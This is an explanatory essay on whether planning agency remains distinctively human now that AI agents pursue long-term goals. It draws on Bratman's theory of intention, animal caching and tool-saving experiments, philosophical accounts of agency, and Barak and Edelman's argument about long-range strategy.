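# Human agency when AI agents can plan and pursue long-term goals

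## What planning and pursuing a distant goal involve

Human agency is people's capacity to decide what to do and carry it out. They exercise much of it by planning. People start working towards a degree or a business years before they have it, work out the steps as they go, and keep going through long periods when little seems to happen. They have long thought that this sets them apart.

AI agents now make plans too. An AI agent is a language model (a program trained on a large amount of text to produce more text) running in a loop with tools and memory, which let it act on the world and respond to the results. Some agents work on a task for hours without anyone checking on them. It is therefore unclear whether anything about planning remains distinctively human, and what a person's agency consists of when they mostly direct and supervise.

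For example, a founder asks an AI agent to open an online shop and make it profitable within a year. She gives it a budget, access to a payment account and a few rules, then goes back to her day job.

### Five activities

Planning the shop involves at least five jobs, which different parties can do. Somebody chooses the *final goal*, the one pursued for its own sake, which here is a shop in profit by the end of the year. Somebody finds steps towards it, such as choosing a product to sell and a supplier to buy it from. Somebody carries out those steps. When the supplier raises its prices in March, somebody decides whether to reconsider the plan or keep to it. And somebody judges the result, which is hard if the shop ends the year slightly in profit but with a storeroom full of unsold stock.

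Most steps aim at *subgoals*, states of affairs that people pursue because they serve a final goal. A thousand visitors a month is a subgoal for the shop, because it benefits only from visitors who eventually buy something. An essay on the site Read the Sequences, which calls final goals "terminal" values and subgoals "instrumental" values, points out that people rarely lose track of this distinction in practice. Few of them drive to the supermarket for chocolate once they know that the chocolate is gone. They get confused when they talk about goals in the abstract. The labels are also relative, which adds to the confusion. The founder may want the profit so that she can leave her job, and then the final goal of this undertaking is a subgoal in a larger one.

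Researchers have tended to study these activities separately. *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) observed that AI research had concentrated on computing a sequence of actions that reaches a given goal, while decision theory took the options as given and asked how to choose among them. Cognitive scientists still use the word "planning" narrowly. *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning* (Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues) defines it as mentally simulating where possible courses of action would lead and picking the one with the highest expected value. That definition leaves out where the goal came from and whether the person sticks to the choice afterwards.

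The five activities can also be divided among more than one agent. In a review of Bratman's *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*, Millgram points out that people who give orders rightly expect those who carry them out to plan coherently. A battalion commander acting on orders can still fail as a planner, in the same way as someone who runs her own life.

### Plans as commitments

Settling on a plan is different from liking the idea of it. Makowski's *Intention inertia and the plasticity of planning* (2016) calls Michael Bratman's account of intentions for the future the most influential. In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, Bratman asks why people should settle anything ahead of time instead of deciding when the time comes. Part of his answer is that deliberation takes time, and there is often none to spare at the moment of action. The rest is that deciding early helps people coordinate.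 If he means to fly home on Sunday, his wife needs to know when to meet him, and he needs to avoid promising the same hours to somebody else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) adds that an early decision helps where the moment itself would distort judgement, as when someone decides before a party how much to drink.

Plans of this kind are *partial*. In *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, Bratman gives the example of a plan to visit his sister in Boston next month. The plan already leads him to buy an airline ticket and rule out a trip to Paris. It leaves open how he will get from the airport to her house, because he can trust himself to settle that in time. Working out every detail now would take effort he can't spare and require facts he doesn't yet know.

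Plans are also *hierarchical*. In Makowski's example, a plan to visit Japan contains smaller plans for checking the diary, buying tickets and booking a hotel, some of which have to come before others. Bratman (2017), in *Rational Planning Agency*, remarks that someone who drops a lower-level plan for good reason may still be governing her life over time, because she keeps the higher-level plan.

Anyone who has plans faces two demands. First, the plans must supply the means to their ends in time. A person who intends to go to Boston but never gets round to buying the ticket fails by the standards of his own plan, which Bratman calls means-end incoherence. Second, the plans must be consistent with one another and with what the person believes. Desires don't have to meet this second demand. In *Two Faces of Intention*, Bratman (1984) notes that he can rationally want both to play basketball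 and to finish a paper today, knowing that he can't do both, though it would be irrational to *intend* both. How much a plan excludes depends on how detailed it is. Bratman and colleagues point out that a plan to spend all one's cash at lunch conflicts with a plan to pay cash for a book, but not with a plan simply to buy the book, since a credit card would do.

Because a person's plans need to be consistent, an existing plan rules out options that conflict with it. On the Sunday of his flight, Bratman could take an afternoon limousine to the airport, but he has arranged to see an old friend that afternoon, so he rules out the limousine before weighing any options. He then compares only a cab and a bus for speed and cost. He saves deliberation because he never has to consider most of the conceivable ways to spend the day.

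The saving would vanish if people kept reopening settled questions, so plans also have to be *stable*. Suppose someone has chosen the theatre over a piano concert and arrives to find the tickets more expensive than expected. She has some reason to reconsider, but going in may still be sensible, because reconsidering takes time and can disrupt other arrangements. Bratman concludes that it can be reasonable for people to carry out an intention that they would reasonably have dropped if they had reconsidered it. In practice, whether people reconsider is usually a matter of habit rather than deliberation.

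A machine has no such habits until a designer supplies them. Bratman and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with an imaginary robot, Rosie, which takes a replacement tube to repair a faulty video display. If Rosie finds that somebody has turned the contrast down, it benefits immediately from reconsidering its plan. If the old tube is repairable, and repair is very slightly better than replacement, working this out may take more effort than it is worth. Rosie might also ignore a spare tube of another make that is slightly better than the one it brought. That is a mistake if comparing the two would have been quick, but sensible if the comparison would have kept Rosie from more important work. The designer can adjust how readily Rosie reconsiders, but reducing needless reconsideration means missing more opportunities, and vice versa. The founder's agent faces the same trade-off in March, when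 the supplier raises its prices.

*Planning agency* is the capacity to commit to partial plans, fill them in later, stick to them, and revise them for reasons. An agent can have goals without it. A creature that always did whatever seemed most promising at that moment would pursue goals without having plans, and Bratman accepts that some goal-directed agents are not planning agents. Critics have disputed several parts of the account. *Plans, Planning, and Intention* (2026), an anonymised conference abstract, draws on reinforcement learning, where agents learn from the outcomes of their choices, to dispute the clean switch from settling on an end to finding means.

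### Why planning is hard

If a planner must make N decisions in a row, with K options at each, there are K^N possible sequences. Four decisions with three options each give 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 sequences, which a person could write out by hand. A shop that makes one decision a month for a year, with five options each time, has 5^12, or 244,140,625, possible sequences. Checking one per second would take nearly eight years. A computer could check them faster, but if the shop made one decision a week, the number of sequences would have 37 digits, and no computer could check them all.

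So every planner takes shortcuts, and psychologists have some idea which ones people use. Kuperwajs and colleagues describe an experiment in which people moved through a network of choices, each with a gain or a loss, where the best route meant accepting large losses first. They explored several branches, discarded those that looked unpromising, and broke the task into subtasks. In another experiment, people traced the most rewarding path through disks of different sizes that scrolled down a touchscreen. They preferred to look fewer steps ahead, or to replan less often, rather than plan less precisely.

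These shortcuts greatly reduce the shop's 244 million sequences. Looking only three months ahead leaves 5^3 = 125 sequences to compare. Splitting the year into quarters, setting a subgoal for each, and planning each quarter separately leaves 4 × 125 = 500. Immediately discarding three of the five options every month leaves 2^12 = 4,096. But any of these shortcuts can miss the best plan. Suppose a price cut loses money until June but wins loyal customers by December. A planner who looks only three months ahead would judge it a mistake, and one who discards options with early losses would reject it too.

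Skill affects how people direct their effort. Kuperwajs and colleagues report that experts look further ahead than novices in 4-in-a-row, a board game with roughly 10^16 positions in which play can continue. Chess players seem to think longer in positions where extra thought helps more, and this pattern is clearer in stronger players. But even skilled planners have reason to leave plans incomplete. If the founder decided on December's advertising in January, she would be doing so without knowing how November went.

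### Three kinds of long horizon

People call a task "long-horizon" for three largely unrelated reasons. The first is that it has many dependent steps. In a long calculation, each line uses the one before, so an early mistake spoils everything after it. The second is that the work takes a long time. Labelling ten thousand photographs takes weeks, but no label depends on another and each can be checked immediately. The third is that the result takes a long time to appear. A grower may choose which apple trees to plant in an afternoon but not learn for years whether she chose well.

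In planning, a *long-horizon task* is one that has many dependent steps or whose success nobody can know until long after the first step. Long hours alone don't make a task long-horizon, but the best-known measure for AI agents, the 50% time horizon, measures only working time. It is the length of task, in skilled-human hours, that an agent completes half the time. Running the shop involves dependent steps, delayed results and long hours. Its advertising depends on its prices and its prices on its supplier, there is a great deal of work, and a poor choice of product in February may not show until the returns come in that autumn.

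### What an AI agent is made of, and who does what

The language model in an AI agent only produces text, and ordinary software around it does the rest. That software first gives the model the founder's request, any standing rules from the company that supplies the agent, and a list of tools, which are programs such as a web browser or a payment service. To use a tool, the model writes a request, for example to look up shipping rates. The software runs the tool and adds the result to a running record, and the model processes the longer record to produce its next request. This repeats until the model produces text saying that the work is done or the agent reaches a limit on time or money.

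Memory is the hard part because a model can take in only so much text at once, and running a shop for a year produces more than that. Agents therefore write notes to files, replace older parts of the record with summaries, and load back what looks relevant. A detail left out of a summary can't affect later steps unless the agent can recover it with a tool.

This also means that an agent's plan is usually just more text in the record or in a notes file. Older designs gave plans their own store. Bratman and colleagues specified separate stores for beliefs, desires and intentions, and *Planning Agents* places their design in a family built on those three. A language-model agent has no separate store for plans unless somebody builds one, so whether its written plan works as a commitment depends on how closely its later steps follow it.

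The founder is the agent's *principal*, the person on whose behalf it acts. Her *direction* of the agent consists of setting its final goal and the limits within which it may pursue that goal. Her *supervision* consists of watching what it does, stopping or correcting it, and revising its instructions afterwards. Under meaningful human control, the system responds to the relevant human reasons and some person can properly answer for what it does. Whether direction and supervision together give her such control depends a good deal on how they work in practice.

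In theory, the five activities are easy to divide. The founder chooses the final goal and judges the result, and the agent finds the steps and carries them out. They share the decisions about when to reconsider. The agent may change suppliers by itself, but it should consult her before it gives up on the product or exceeds the budget.

The division becomes less clear once the work begins. Bratman left the trip from the airport open to settle himself later, whereas the founder has left nearly everything for the agent to settle. She said "profitable" without saying whether one good month would count, or whether her own unpaid evenings are a cost. If the agent picks an answer and works towards it, it has filled in part of the final goal as well as the means. She also relies on the agent when she judges the result, since the sales figures and the explanation of them reach her in a report it wrote.

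## The view that full planning agency belongs to persons

Someone can accept that the founder's agent finds the supplier, sets the prices and writes the report she relies on, and still hold that only she plans in the full sense. People who take this view disagree about what the agent lacks. Some think it has no life of its own to plan, others that it has no living body, and others that nobody holds it to account. Before AI agents existed, psychologists set human planning apart on simpler grounds that researchers could test. They claimed that no other animal acts today for a need it will have tomorrow.

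### Acting for tomorrow's needs

The Bischof-Köhler hypothesis is that only humans can set aside what they want now and act for what they will want later. A squirrel that buries nuts in autumn doesn't refute it, because the squirrel may bury them by instinct. A hungry animal that looks for food doesn't refute it either, because it is meeting a present need. *Neuroscientist's Behavioral Toolbox for Studying Episodic-Like Memory* traces one test of such planning to an Estonian tale about a girl who dreams of a pudding she can't eat because she has no spoon. She then puts a spoon under her pillow in case the dream comes back. To pass the "spoon test", an animal has to get a tool ready for a need that will arise later and somewhere else, without any prompt from its surroundings.

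California scrub-jays hide food and return for it, which makes them natural candidates for planning. *Testing two competing hypotheses for Eurasian jays' caching for the future* (Amodio, Brea and colleagues, 2021) describes a 2007 test of them. For six days each bird had access to one of two compartments, only one of which had food during the first two hours of the morning. On the sixth evening, for the only time in the experiment, the birds could store food in both. According to *Time in mind*, a review of research on how animals and people deal with time, the eight jays stored an average of about 16.3 items in the compartment without breakfast and about 5.4 in the other. They could not have learned this by trial and error, because until that evening they had received only powdered food, which they couldn't store. In a second experiment each compartment offered a different food, and the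 jays preferred to store in each one the food it had lacked.

Sceptics suggested that jays like to put a food where they haven't come across it before. This would protect the food from thieves, and a bird could do it without anticipating breakfast. Amodio and colleagues tested this explanation against planning in a colony of nine Eurasian jays. Each bird visited three compartments in rotation for nine days, while the food alternated between peanuts and macadamia nuts. In a given compartment it might find peanuts, then macadamias, then peanuts again. A jay that liked to spread its food would then store macadamias there, having met them less often, while a jay that planned ahead would store peanuts, because its next visit was due to bring macadamias. The jays distributed their stores about evenly across the compartments, which matched neither prediction, and they did so again when the researchers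 alternated food with no food.

The ape experiment avoids the problem of instinctive hoarding. In *Apes save tools for future use* (2006), Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call taught five bonobos and five orangutans, by Scientific American's count, to get food out of an apparatus with a tool. They then blocked the apparatus and let each ape choose between the right tool and three useless ones. The ape went to a waiting room, and the researchers cleared away whatever it had left behind. An hour later, the ape could return and get the food if it had taken the right tool and kept it. The apes did this more often than the baseline rate, even when the wait was 14 hours.

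Can Kabadayi and Mathias Osvath then ran a similar test with five captive ravens in *Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering* (2017). National Geographic's *We Knew Ravens Are Smart. But Not This Smart* (2017) describes how the ravens learned to put a tool into a box to release a reward and to hand a bottle cap to a human in exchange for food. When the researchers later offered the tool or the cap among useless objects, the ravens tended to take it and use it after a delay of 15 minutes or even 17 hours. According to Scientific American, they did so even when it meant passing up a smaller treat.

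Lind (2018), in *What can associative learning do for planning?*, offered a way to explain these results without any thought of the future. In his computer model, each object has a learned value, written *w*. Whenever the animal goes from one object or situation to the next, the value of the earlier one moves part of the way towards the value of what followed:

change in *w* = α × (built-in value of what followed + learned value of what followed − *w*)

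Lind set the learning rate α to 0.2 and the value of the good food to 6. If the learned values start at zero and we ignore the small cost of acting, the apparatus's value rises to 0.2 × 6 = 1.2 on the first training trial, when it leads to food. On the second trial, the stone, which is the ravens' tool in Lind's account, leads to an apparatus now worth 1.2, so the stone's value rises to 0.2 × 1.2 = 0.24. After enough trials, the stone's value approaches 6. A similar rule strengthens the habit of picking up the stone. The small treat is worth only 2, so a well-trained simulated raven will usually leave the treat and take the stone.

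Lind ran 500 simulated animals through each study, and they reproduced the main patterns. The simulated ravens did better than the simulated apes, as the real ones had, because the ravens got more training and could learn that the other objects were useless. The real ravens did better with the tool than the simulated ones, however. When Lind removed the learned values of objects, the simulated animals failed altogether and chose the small treat. He concluded that researchers can't rule out associative learning in these studies, but this doesn't show that the animals relied on it.

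One experiment is harder to explain by supposing that crows learn a single value for each tool. In *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use*, crows watched researchers set up one of several pieces of apparatus and later chose an object to take with them. Three of the four crows tested changed their choice to suit the apparatus they had seen. But only four of the nine crows in the study completed the initial training, and a crow might still have learned by association which tool goes with which apparatus.

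The animal evidence is mixed in other ways. According to *Is episodic-like memory like episodic memory?*, Canada jays did not repeat the scrub-jays' success in the breakfast test, and rats and rhesus macaques appear to fail a related test that squirrel monkeys pass. Apes also seem to prepare less when they need more than one thing. In *Apes produce tools for future use*, Bräuer and Call (2015) found that apes who needed eight tools made fewer than two per trial in advance, although they often made more once they could reach the food.

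This evidence makes it hard to maintain that only humans do things now that serve a later need, though it may be that only humans do them *because* they foresee the need. The experiments also don't test most of planning agency. The ravens had to choose an object and keep hold of it, but they didn't have to leave part of a plan open, fit the plan around others, or decide whether a change of circumstances was a good reason to drop it. Those abilities matter in the arguments about AI, and an AI agent at least appears to have some of them.

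### Governing one's own life

When the founder decides to open a shop, she has to fit it around everything else she means to do. The shop takes evenings she could have spent with friends and savings she could have put towards a house. If she gives up in June, she is the one who wasted the spring. Her plans need to be consistent with one another because she has only one life in which to carry them out, and by sticking to them she decides how that life will go.

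The agent has no such life. It has a record of one task and no plans of its own that running the shop could interfere with. The company that supplies it could start ten copies, each committed to a different product, and there would be no single life in which the ten plans clashed. If somebody deleted the record in June, the agent would have wasted nothing. So if the agent ought to stick to its plan, that is only because the founder wants the shop to succeed. Defenders of this argument conclude that the commitment is hers and that the agent is part of how she carries it out.

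van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, help to place what is missing, because they separate several things that people mean by autonomy. A laboratory in which an AI system designs experiments and a robot runs them is *self-driven*: it can keep going for a long time without human feedback. A cat is also *authentic*, meaning that what it does depends on what this particular cat has experienced and learned. A person can in addition be *self-governing*, and live by rules that she made for herself. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil think that self-governance requires some form of consciousness, and among agents they credit only humans with it. The founder's agent is clearly self-driven, and whether it is anything more is what the two sides dispute.

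Van Lier's earlier paper, *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, described a language model as the dependent part of a "collaborative agent". The model produces the text, and a human supervises it by writing the prompts, checking the results and knowing what needs correcting. This description fits a chatbot that waits for a person after each answer, but it fits the shop less well because the founder gave one instruction and went back to her day job.

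Critics can point to Millgram's battalion commander, who plans well or badly even though his goal comes from his superiors. The example shows that a planner needn't have chosen the final goal, but it leaves open whether a planner needs a life of his own. The commander has such a life, since he joined the army, could resign, and has to live with what happens to his battalion. To answer the argument properly, critics have to explain what a commitment could be in a system that has no such life.

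Even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't follow that the agent will do worse. Suppose the agent holds to the plan all year, revises it sensibly when the supplier raises its prices, and ends December in profit. A defender of the argument could accept all of this and still say that it was the founder who governed her life, using a very capable instrument. Someone might suspect that an agent with nothing at stake will lose interest in its plans, but that is a separate claim about how such systems behave, and ordinary software can also hold an agent to a plan.

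### Whether language models have intentions

The most direct reply is that any state that has the effects of an intention is an intention. In the AITEC Philosophy Podcast episode *Iwan Williams*, an interview with the University of Copenhagen philosopher, host Sam Bennett describes a person's intention to drink a coffee in two ways. One is how it feels, such as an urge towards the mug. The other is what it does, which is to make her more likely to reach for the mug and less likely to do something else. On a *functional* account, only what the intention does matters, so a system without feelings or a life to lead could still have intentions.

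In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether language models have beliefs, desires and intentions. They take nearly every theory of belief and desire to require internal states that represent the world and stable dispositions to act. They think language models clearly have such internal states. One of their main examples is Othello-GPT, which researchers trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello, such as "F5" and "D6", without telling it the rules or showing it a board. The researchers trained another program, called a probe, to predict from the model's internal activity whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. The probe was wrong only 1.7% of the time, so the model's activity carried information about the board.

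A probe shows that the information is in the model, but not that the model uses it. Williams describes stronger evidence from experiments with true and false statements, which produce different patterns of activity inside language models. When researchers push the pattern for a true statement, such as "Paris is the capital of France", towards the false side, the model responds as if the statement were false.

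None of this amounts to an intention, however. Williams explains that someone who believes there is beer in the fridge is keeping track of how things are, while someone who intends to put beer there is going to change how things are, and there may be no beer there yet. Goldstein and Levinstein are much less sure about intention. They consider whether what a model writes is stable enough to be best explained by the pursuit of a goal, and find the behaviour of models in games suggestive but not decisive.

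Williams doubts that the question has a clean answer. He treats intention as a cluster of features, including directing behaviour, planning and commitment, which a system can have to different extents. According to the podcast's summary, he finds that current models resemble something with intentions in some respects and fall short in others. The founder's agent could easily be a mixed case, since its written plan might direct its next hundred steps and then stop having an effect because a summary left it out. It would be misleading to say either that such an agent simply intends to keep its supplier or that it has nothing like an intention.

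Whether an AI agent has intentions can matter outside philosophy. Williams mentions a traditional view on which a speaker asserts something only if she intends her listener to believe it. If an agent writes to a supplier that the goods arrived damaged, then on that view it has made an assertion only if it intends the supplier to believe this, though the supplier may send a refund either way.

The objection in the conference abstract *Plans, Planning, and Intention* is a different one: Bratman puts intention in the wrong place even for people. If planning is simulating the outcomes of future decisions, an intention can't come first and end the deliberation, because people choose their ends and means together. Suppose the founder can use supplier A, which gives her a 70% chance of getting a product worth £10 an order and a 30% chance of one worth £2. Supplier B offers the same products with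 the chances reversed. The expected values are:

- A: 0.7 × £10 + 0.3 × £2 = £7.60
- B: 0.3 × £10 + 0.7 × £2 = £4.40

She can see that A is the better choice only by working out what would follow from it. If A's chance of the good product fell to 20%, its expected value would drop to £3.60 and she should switch to B. In experiments with several stages, first choices shift when the odds or later rewards change.

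If the abstract is right, any system with a good enough model of its surroundings can plan, and the self-governance argument loses one of its premises. But the experiments the abstract relies on concern how people arrive at a choice, and Bratman was also explaining why they stick to it. People might reach a decision by simulation and then treat it as settled. The objection therefore weakens Bratman's account of the order in which people think more than it weakens his account of commitment.

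The functional account, unlike the argument about governing a life, has consequences for what agents do. An agent with a stable disposition to make the shop profitable should keep pursuing profit when the founder rewords her instructions or when its first approach fails. If small changes in wording changed what it pursued, it would lack the intention and also be bad at running the shop.

### A body with something at stake

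Some philosophers think functional accounts have the wrong starting point. In *embodied* theories of mind, thinking grows out of the activity of living bodies in their surroundings. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) remark in *Transforming Agency* that mindful capacities arose in nature from the evolution of agency, not from playing chess. Calling a language model an agent therefore implies that it is on a path towards having a mind.

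Barandiaran and Almendros set three conditions for autonomous agency. The first, *individuality*, is that an agent's own activity produces it. A bacterium uses food to rebuild the body that finds the food, and it dies if it does this badly. A language model's activity doesn't produce the model or even directly affect it. The second condition, *normativity*, is that an agent generates its own norms or goals. Finding food is good for a starving animal whether or not anybody else wants it to eat, but a model gets its standards of success from the people who train and use it. The third, *interactional asymmetry*, is that an agent is the origin and lasting source of its interactions with its surroundings. They conclude that language models fail the first two conditions and partly fail the third.

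An AI agent comes somewhat closer than a bare language model to being a lasting source of its own activity. The founder's agent keeps itself going from one step to the next, and the notes it writes in February affect what it does in April. But it doesn't maintain the computers it runs on, and the shop's success or failure doesn't change the model inside it unless somebody retrains that model.

Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil leave life and consciousness out of their definition because including them makes it very hard for any machine to qualify. Their definition requires that three things always influence a system's actions and goals: its accessible history (what it has learned and achieved as an individual), its adaptive repertoire (the ways it can act), and its external environment. The system's actions and goals must also change these three things in turn. A cat meets this standard, since it can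 be up to the cat whether it pushes a glass off the table, though not whether it sheds hair. They judged that the language models of 2024 did not meet it, but suggested that designers could work towards it by combining an agent architecture from a 2023 paper by Park and colleagues with modules like Coscientist, a system that uses a language model to run chemistry experiments. Present-day agents with memory and tools go some way in that direction.

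The two sides disagree about whether having something at stake is part of planning or only part of how planning arose in animals. A defender of embodiment can say that without a stake nothing counts as success *for the agent*, and its "mistakes" are only outcomes the founder dislikes. An opponent can answer that we can see that a plan is bad without knowing whose success it serves. If the agent advertises a winter sale and forgets to order any stock, it has failed to supply the means to its end, which is a planning failure by Bratman's standards, whoever wanted the sale.

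Barandiaran and Almendros's argument concerns what a language model is, so they don't expect a model that fails their conditions to perform poorly. They accept that language models match or surpass people on many tests, and add that few people master complex planning, which they mention as one of the models' arguable weaknesses. They describe a language model as a "library-that-talks", which can work through a task that has a purpose without having the purpose itself.

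Some neuroscientists draw a bolder conclusion by comparing AI systems with animals. The Transmitter's *NeuroAI and the hidden complexity of agency* compares them unfavourably with a mouse that raids a pantry day after day. The mouse has to balance several competing objectives over a long period, and evolution has had hundreds of millions of years to make animals good at that. According to the essay, engineers can't expect the same ability from simply joining separate modules for perceiving, planning and acting. This view predicts that AI agents will struggle to stay coherent over long periods until designers borrow more from animals. The essay's example is that nobody could yet trust an agent to submit a grant proposal through a government website. Such examples can go out of date within months, but the general prediction can still be tested, and success at long, open-ended tasks would count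 against it.

### Agency as something people grant

Timaite and Castelle, in *Agents without Agency*, think all these attempts to find agency inside a system are mistaken. They draw on sociology and anthropology to argue that agency is a status people attribute to one another, and now sometimes to machines. They therefore reject the common claim that AI systems are becoming "more agentic", because they think a system contains no quantity of agency that could increase. A study they cite found that the same chatbot can seem like an agent to one user and not to another.

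Timaite and Castelle take their account of agency from the anthropologists Enfield and Kockelman, who describe it along two dimensions. *Flexibility* covers controlling one's behaviour, designing it to achieve something, and anticipating how others will react. *Accountability* covers being open to praise and blame, and having rights and duties to act and to give reasons. Timaite and Castelle compared six definitions of an agent from AI research in the 1990s. All six included control and design, but only Cristiano Castelfranchi's included any part of accountability, namely obligations between agents.

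If the founder's agent orders five hundred faulty lamps and sells them, the customers will want their money back from her. The agent can generate an explanation of why it chose that supplier, but nobody can fine it or take away its licence to trade. On this view, the founder counts as an agent because she can be held accountable for the lamps. Timaite and Castelle warn that companies benefit from describing their products as autonomous agents, because people may then blame the product instead of the company that made it.

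This argument is awkward for anyone who thinks that full agency belongs to persons by nature. If agency depends on how people treat one another, they could extend it to machines. Courts, banks and customers might start to hold an AI agent itself answerable, perhaps by requiring it to carry insurance, and it would then gain agency without any change to its software. Persons would have a special position only as long as people reserved this treatment for them.

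Barandiaran and Almendros reject this kind of view, which they call "social relationism", because they don't think a contingent convention can settle what a system is. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil give a practical reason to agree. People whose cat pushes things off tables stop leaving mugs there because of what the cat does. Attributions of agency guide what people expect and how far they trust, so they can be wrong, and wrong ones are harmful. If the founder wrongly treats her agent as a colleague who understands why selling faulty lamps is bad, she will check its orders less than she should.

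Timaite and Castelle's own framework also makes it hard to avoid talking about degrees. They mark control, design and anticipation as present or absent in each definition, but an agent that anticipates how customers will react to a price rise can surely do so well or badly. They may be right that these capacities don't amount to agency until other people hold the agent to account. The capacities can still improve, and somebody deciding how much of a business to hand over to an agent needs to know whether they have improved.

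The argument leads to predictions about how people will describe AI agents, but not about whether the lamps will sell. If it is right, whether people call a system an agent would depend on who is judging it and what the law says about it, as well as on how capable it is. Companies would also emphasise their products' autonomy most when there is blame to avoid. Researchers could test both predictions with surveys and court records, without measuring how well the system plans.

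## The view that people keep the advantage in long-range strategy

One defence of human planning, based on results, holds that AI will overtake people at most skilled work but won't gain much of a lead in deciding where a company or a country should be in ten years. This is separate from arguments that AI lacks a life, a body or any standing to take the blame, because an agent could lack all three and still run a shop better than its founder would.

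The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman made this case in 2022 in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, responding to the fear that AI systems with goals of their own would outmanoeuvre humanity. They expected AI to surpass people at software engineering, hacking, marketing and visual design, and accepted for the sake of argument that somebody will build a system that pursues goals over years. But they doubted that such a system would be much more powerful than people who use AI for shorter jobs and set the strategy themselves.

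### Work that people can judge now, and work they can't

Their argument starts from a distinction between short-term and long-term work. People can judge a bridge design, a piece of software or a scientific paper on its own merits. The bridge has to stand for decades, but engineers can test the design for stability before anyone builds it. By contrast, nobody can assess a company's ten-year strategy with confidence until the company has carried it out. Similarly, choosing shares to maximise next week's return is short-term work, while working out how to maximise a company's value over a decade is long-term. The founder's agent does short-term work when it writes a product page, and something closer to strategy when it decides what kind of shop the founder should run.

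Barak and Edelman put engineers and scientists on the short-term side and chief executives and politicians on the long-term side. A commenter on their essay objected that the mathematician Hamilton outlined a proof of the Poincaré conjecture long before anyone could tell whether it would work, which became clear only when Perelman turned the outline into a proof. Many executives, meanwhile, focus mostly on quarterly results. The distinction seems sound for individual decisions but works poorly for classifying jobs.

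### Why extra skill might stop paying

Barak and Edelman next argue that skill at prediction has diminishing returns as the horizon grows. A sophisticated weather model easily beats a simple one for tomorrow, but its advantage shrinks in longer forecasts until neither does better than the seasonal average. They expect the same in business and politics, where results depend on large numbers of people who are hard to predict.

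Some made-up numbers show how quickly this can happen. Suppose the founder's estimate of the demand for lamps is 1% out, and the error doubles every month. After six months she is 64% out and might as well assume that sales will match last year's. An agent that starts with half her error is 64% out after seven months, so it has gained one month. An agent that starts with a thousandth of her error gains about ten. In general, a starting error *e* grows to a limit *L* after

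log₂(*L* / *e*) months

and each further month of foresight takes twice the precision. Real markets needn't behave so regularly, and Barak and Edelman don't claim that they meet the formal definition of chaos. They need only the weaker point that small differences at the start can lead to large ones later.

Critics reply that some things about the future are predictable. Wealth and technology have grown for centuries. A company can also plan to build up money, knowledge and allies, which will help it in most of the futures it might face, without foreseeing any of them in detail. A defender can answer that simple rules already capture steady trends, so a cleverer planner gains little from them. This seems right about *noticing* a trend but less clearly right about exploiting it, since everyone can see that computers get cheaper and only some companies profit from it.

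### Two firms

Barak and Edelman propose comparing two firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, and the other with AI in every role. They think people are wrong to imagine an unaided person competing with a powerful AI system, because people will have AI tools too. If their argument is right, AI engineers matter a great deal to both firms, but replacing the human chief executive with an AI makes much less difference.

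Barak and Edelman described two ways in which AI could help run a company. An "AI advisor" would simulate the effects of decisions and perhaps suggest some, explaining each suggestion in terms of something people can measure. It might recommend selling a product at a loss to gain market share, and the human executive would decide. An "AI CEO" would pick a whole strategy that has no short explanation and pays off only if the firm sticks to it, so the board would have to follow it blindly. Barak and Edelman compared this to a chess program that sacrifices its queen, where the only justification may be an enormous tree of moves and replies. They saw little or no evidence that such strategies work outside games, and they doubted that a sensible board would trust one.

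They also point out that checking an answer is often easier than finding it, so an AI system could justify to people something they would never have discovered. This works for a mathematical proof but less well for strategy, which by their own definition nobody can judge with confidence in advance. A board can fully understand the case for selling at a loss and still not know whether selling is a good idea. So the human executive who listens to an AI adviser may also be relying on trust, although the decisions she takes on trust are smaller and she can stop after any of them.

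If extra skill stops helping beyond some horizon, the human executive and the AI one are about equally good there, so the argument doesn't quite show that people keep an advantage. Barak and Edelman likewise expect any lead the AI executive has to be small. The board would then have to choose on other grounds. It may trust a person more, but a person costs more and works more slowly.

### What Swedish test scores can show

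Barak and Edelman argue that if raw ability mattered most at long range, companies and countries would pick leaders from the top 0.1% of the population, about three standard deviations above the mean. A standard deviation measures how spread out scores are, and about two thirds of people score within one standard deviation of the average. They check this argument against figures from Dal Bó and colleagues on Swedish men's scores on army entrance tests. The last column below converts the average scores into shares of the population, assuming scores follow a normal curve.

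| Occupation | Standard deviations above the mean | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) | Share of men who score higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 0.4 | 675 | 34% |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 0.6 | 1,046 | 27% |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 0.85 | 1,926 | 20% |
| Members of parliament | 0.7 | 802 | 24% |
| Lawyers and judges | 0.9 | 568 | 18% |
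| Doctors | 1.2 | 640 | 12% |

The average head of a large Swedish firm scores lower on the test than the average doctor but earns three times as much. One man in five would outscore him. This is good evidence that companies don't choose their leaders mainly for the ability the test measures, but much weaker evidence that the ability is of little use in the job.

Companies also want executives to have qualities such as experience, charm and stamina, and selecting for many qualities at once lowers the average on each. Suppose a board gives equal weight to twelve unrelated qualities and finds someone three standard deviations above the mean on the combined score. On average, that person will be only 3 ÷ √12, or about 0.87, standard deviations above the mean on any one quality, which is almost exactly the figure for large firms. Yet cleverness in this example helps an executive as much as each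 of the other eleven qualities, so a cleverer but otherwise identical candidate would do a better job. Doctors, by contrast, had to pass exams that probably require the same skills as the army's test.

However, the table also shows that scores rise with the size of the firm, from 0.4 to 0.85, and so does pay. If ability made no difference at the top, it would be odd for the firms with the most at stake to have the higher-scoring leaders. Barak and Edelman find it implausible that companies would do better with cleverer executives than they now hire, given how much they already pay. But the high pay may equally mean that good executives are scarce and valuable.

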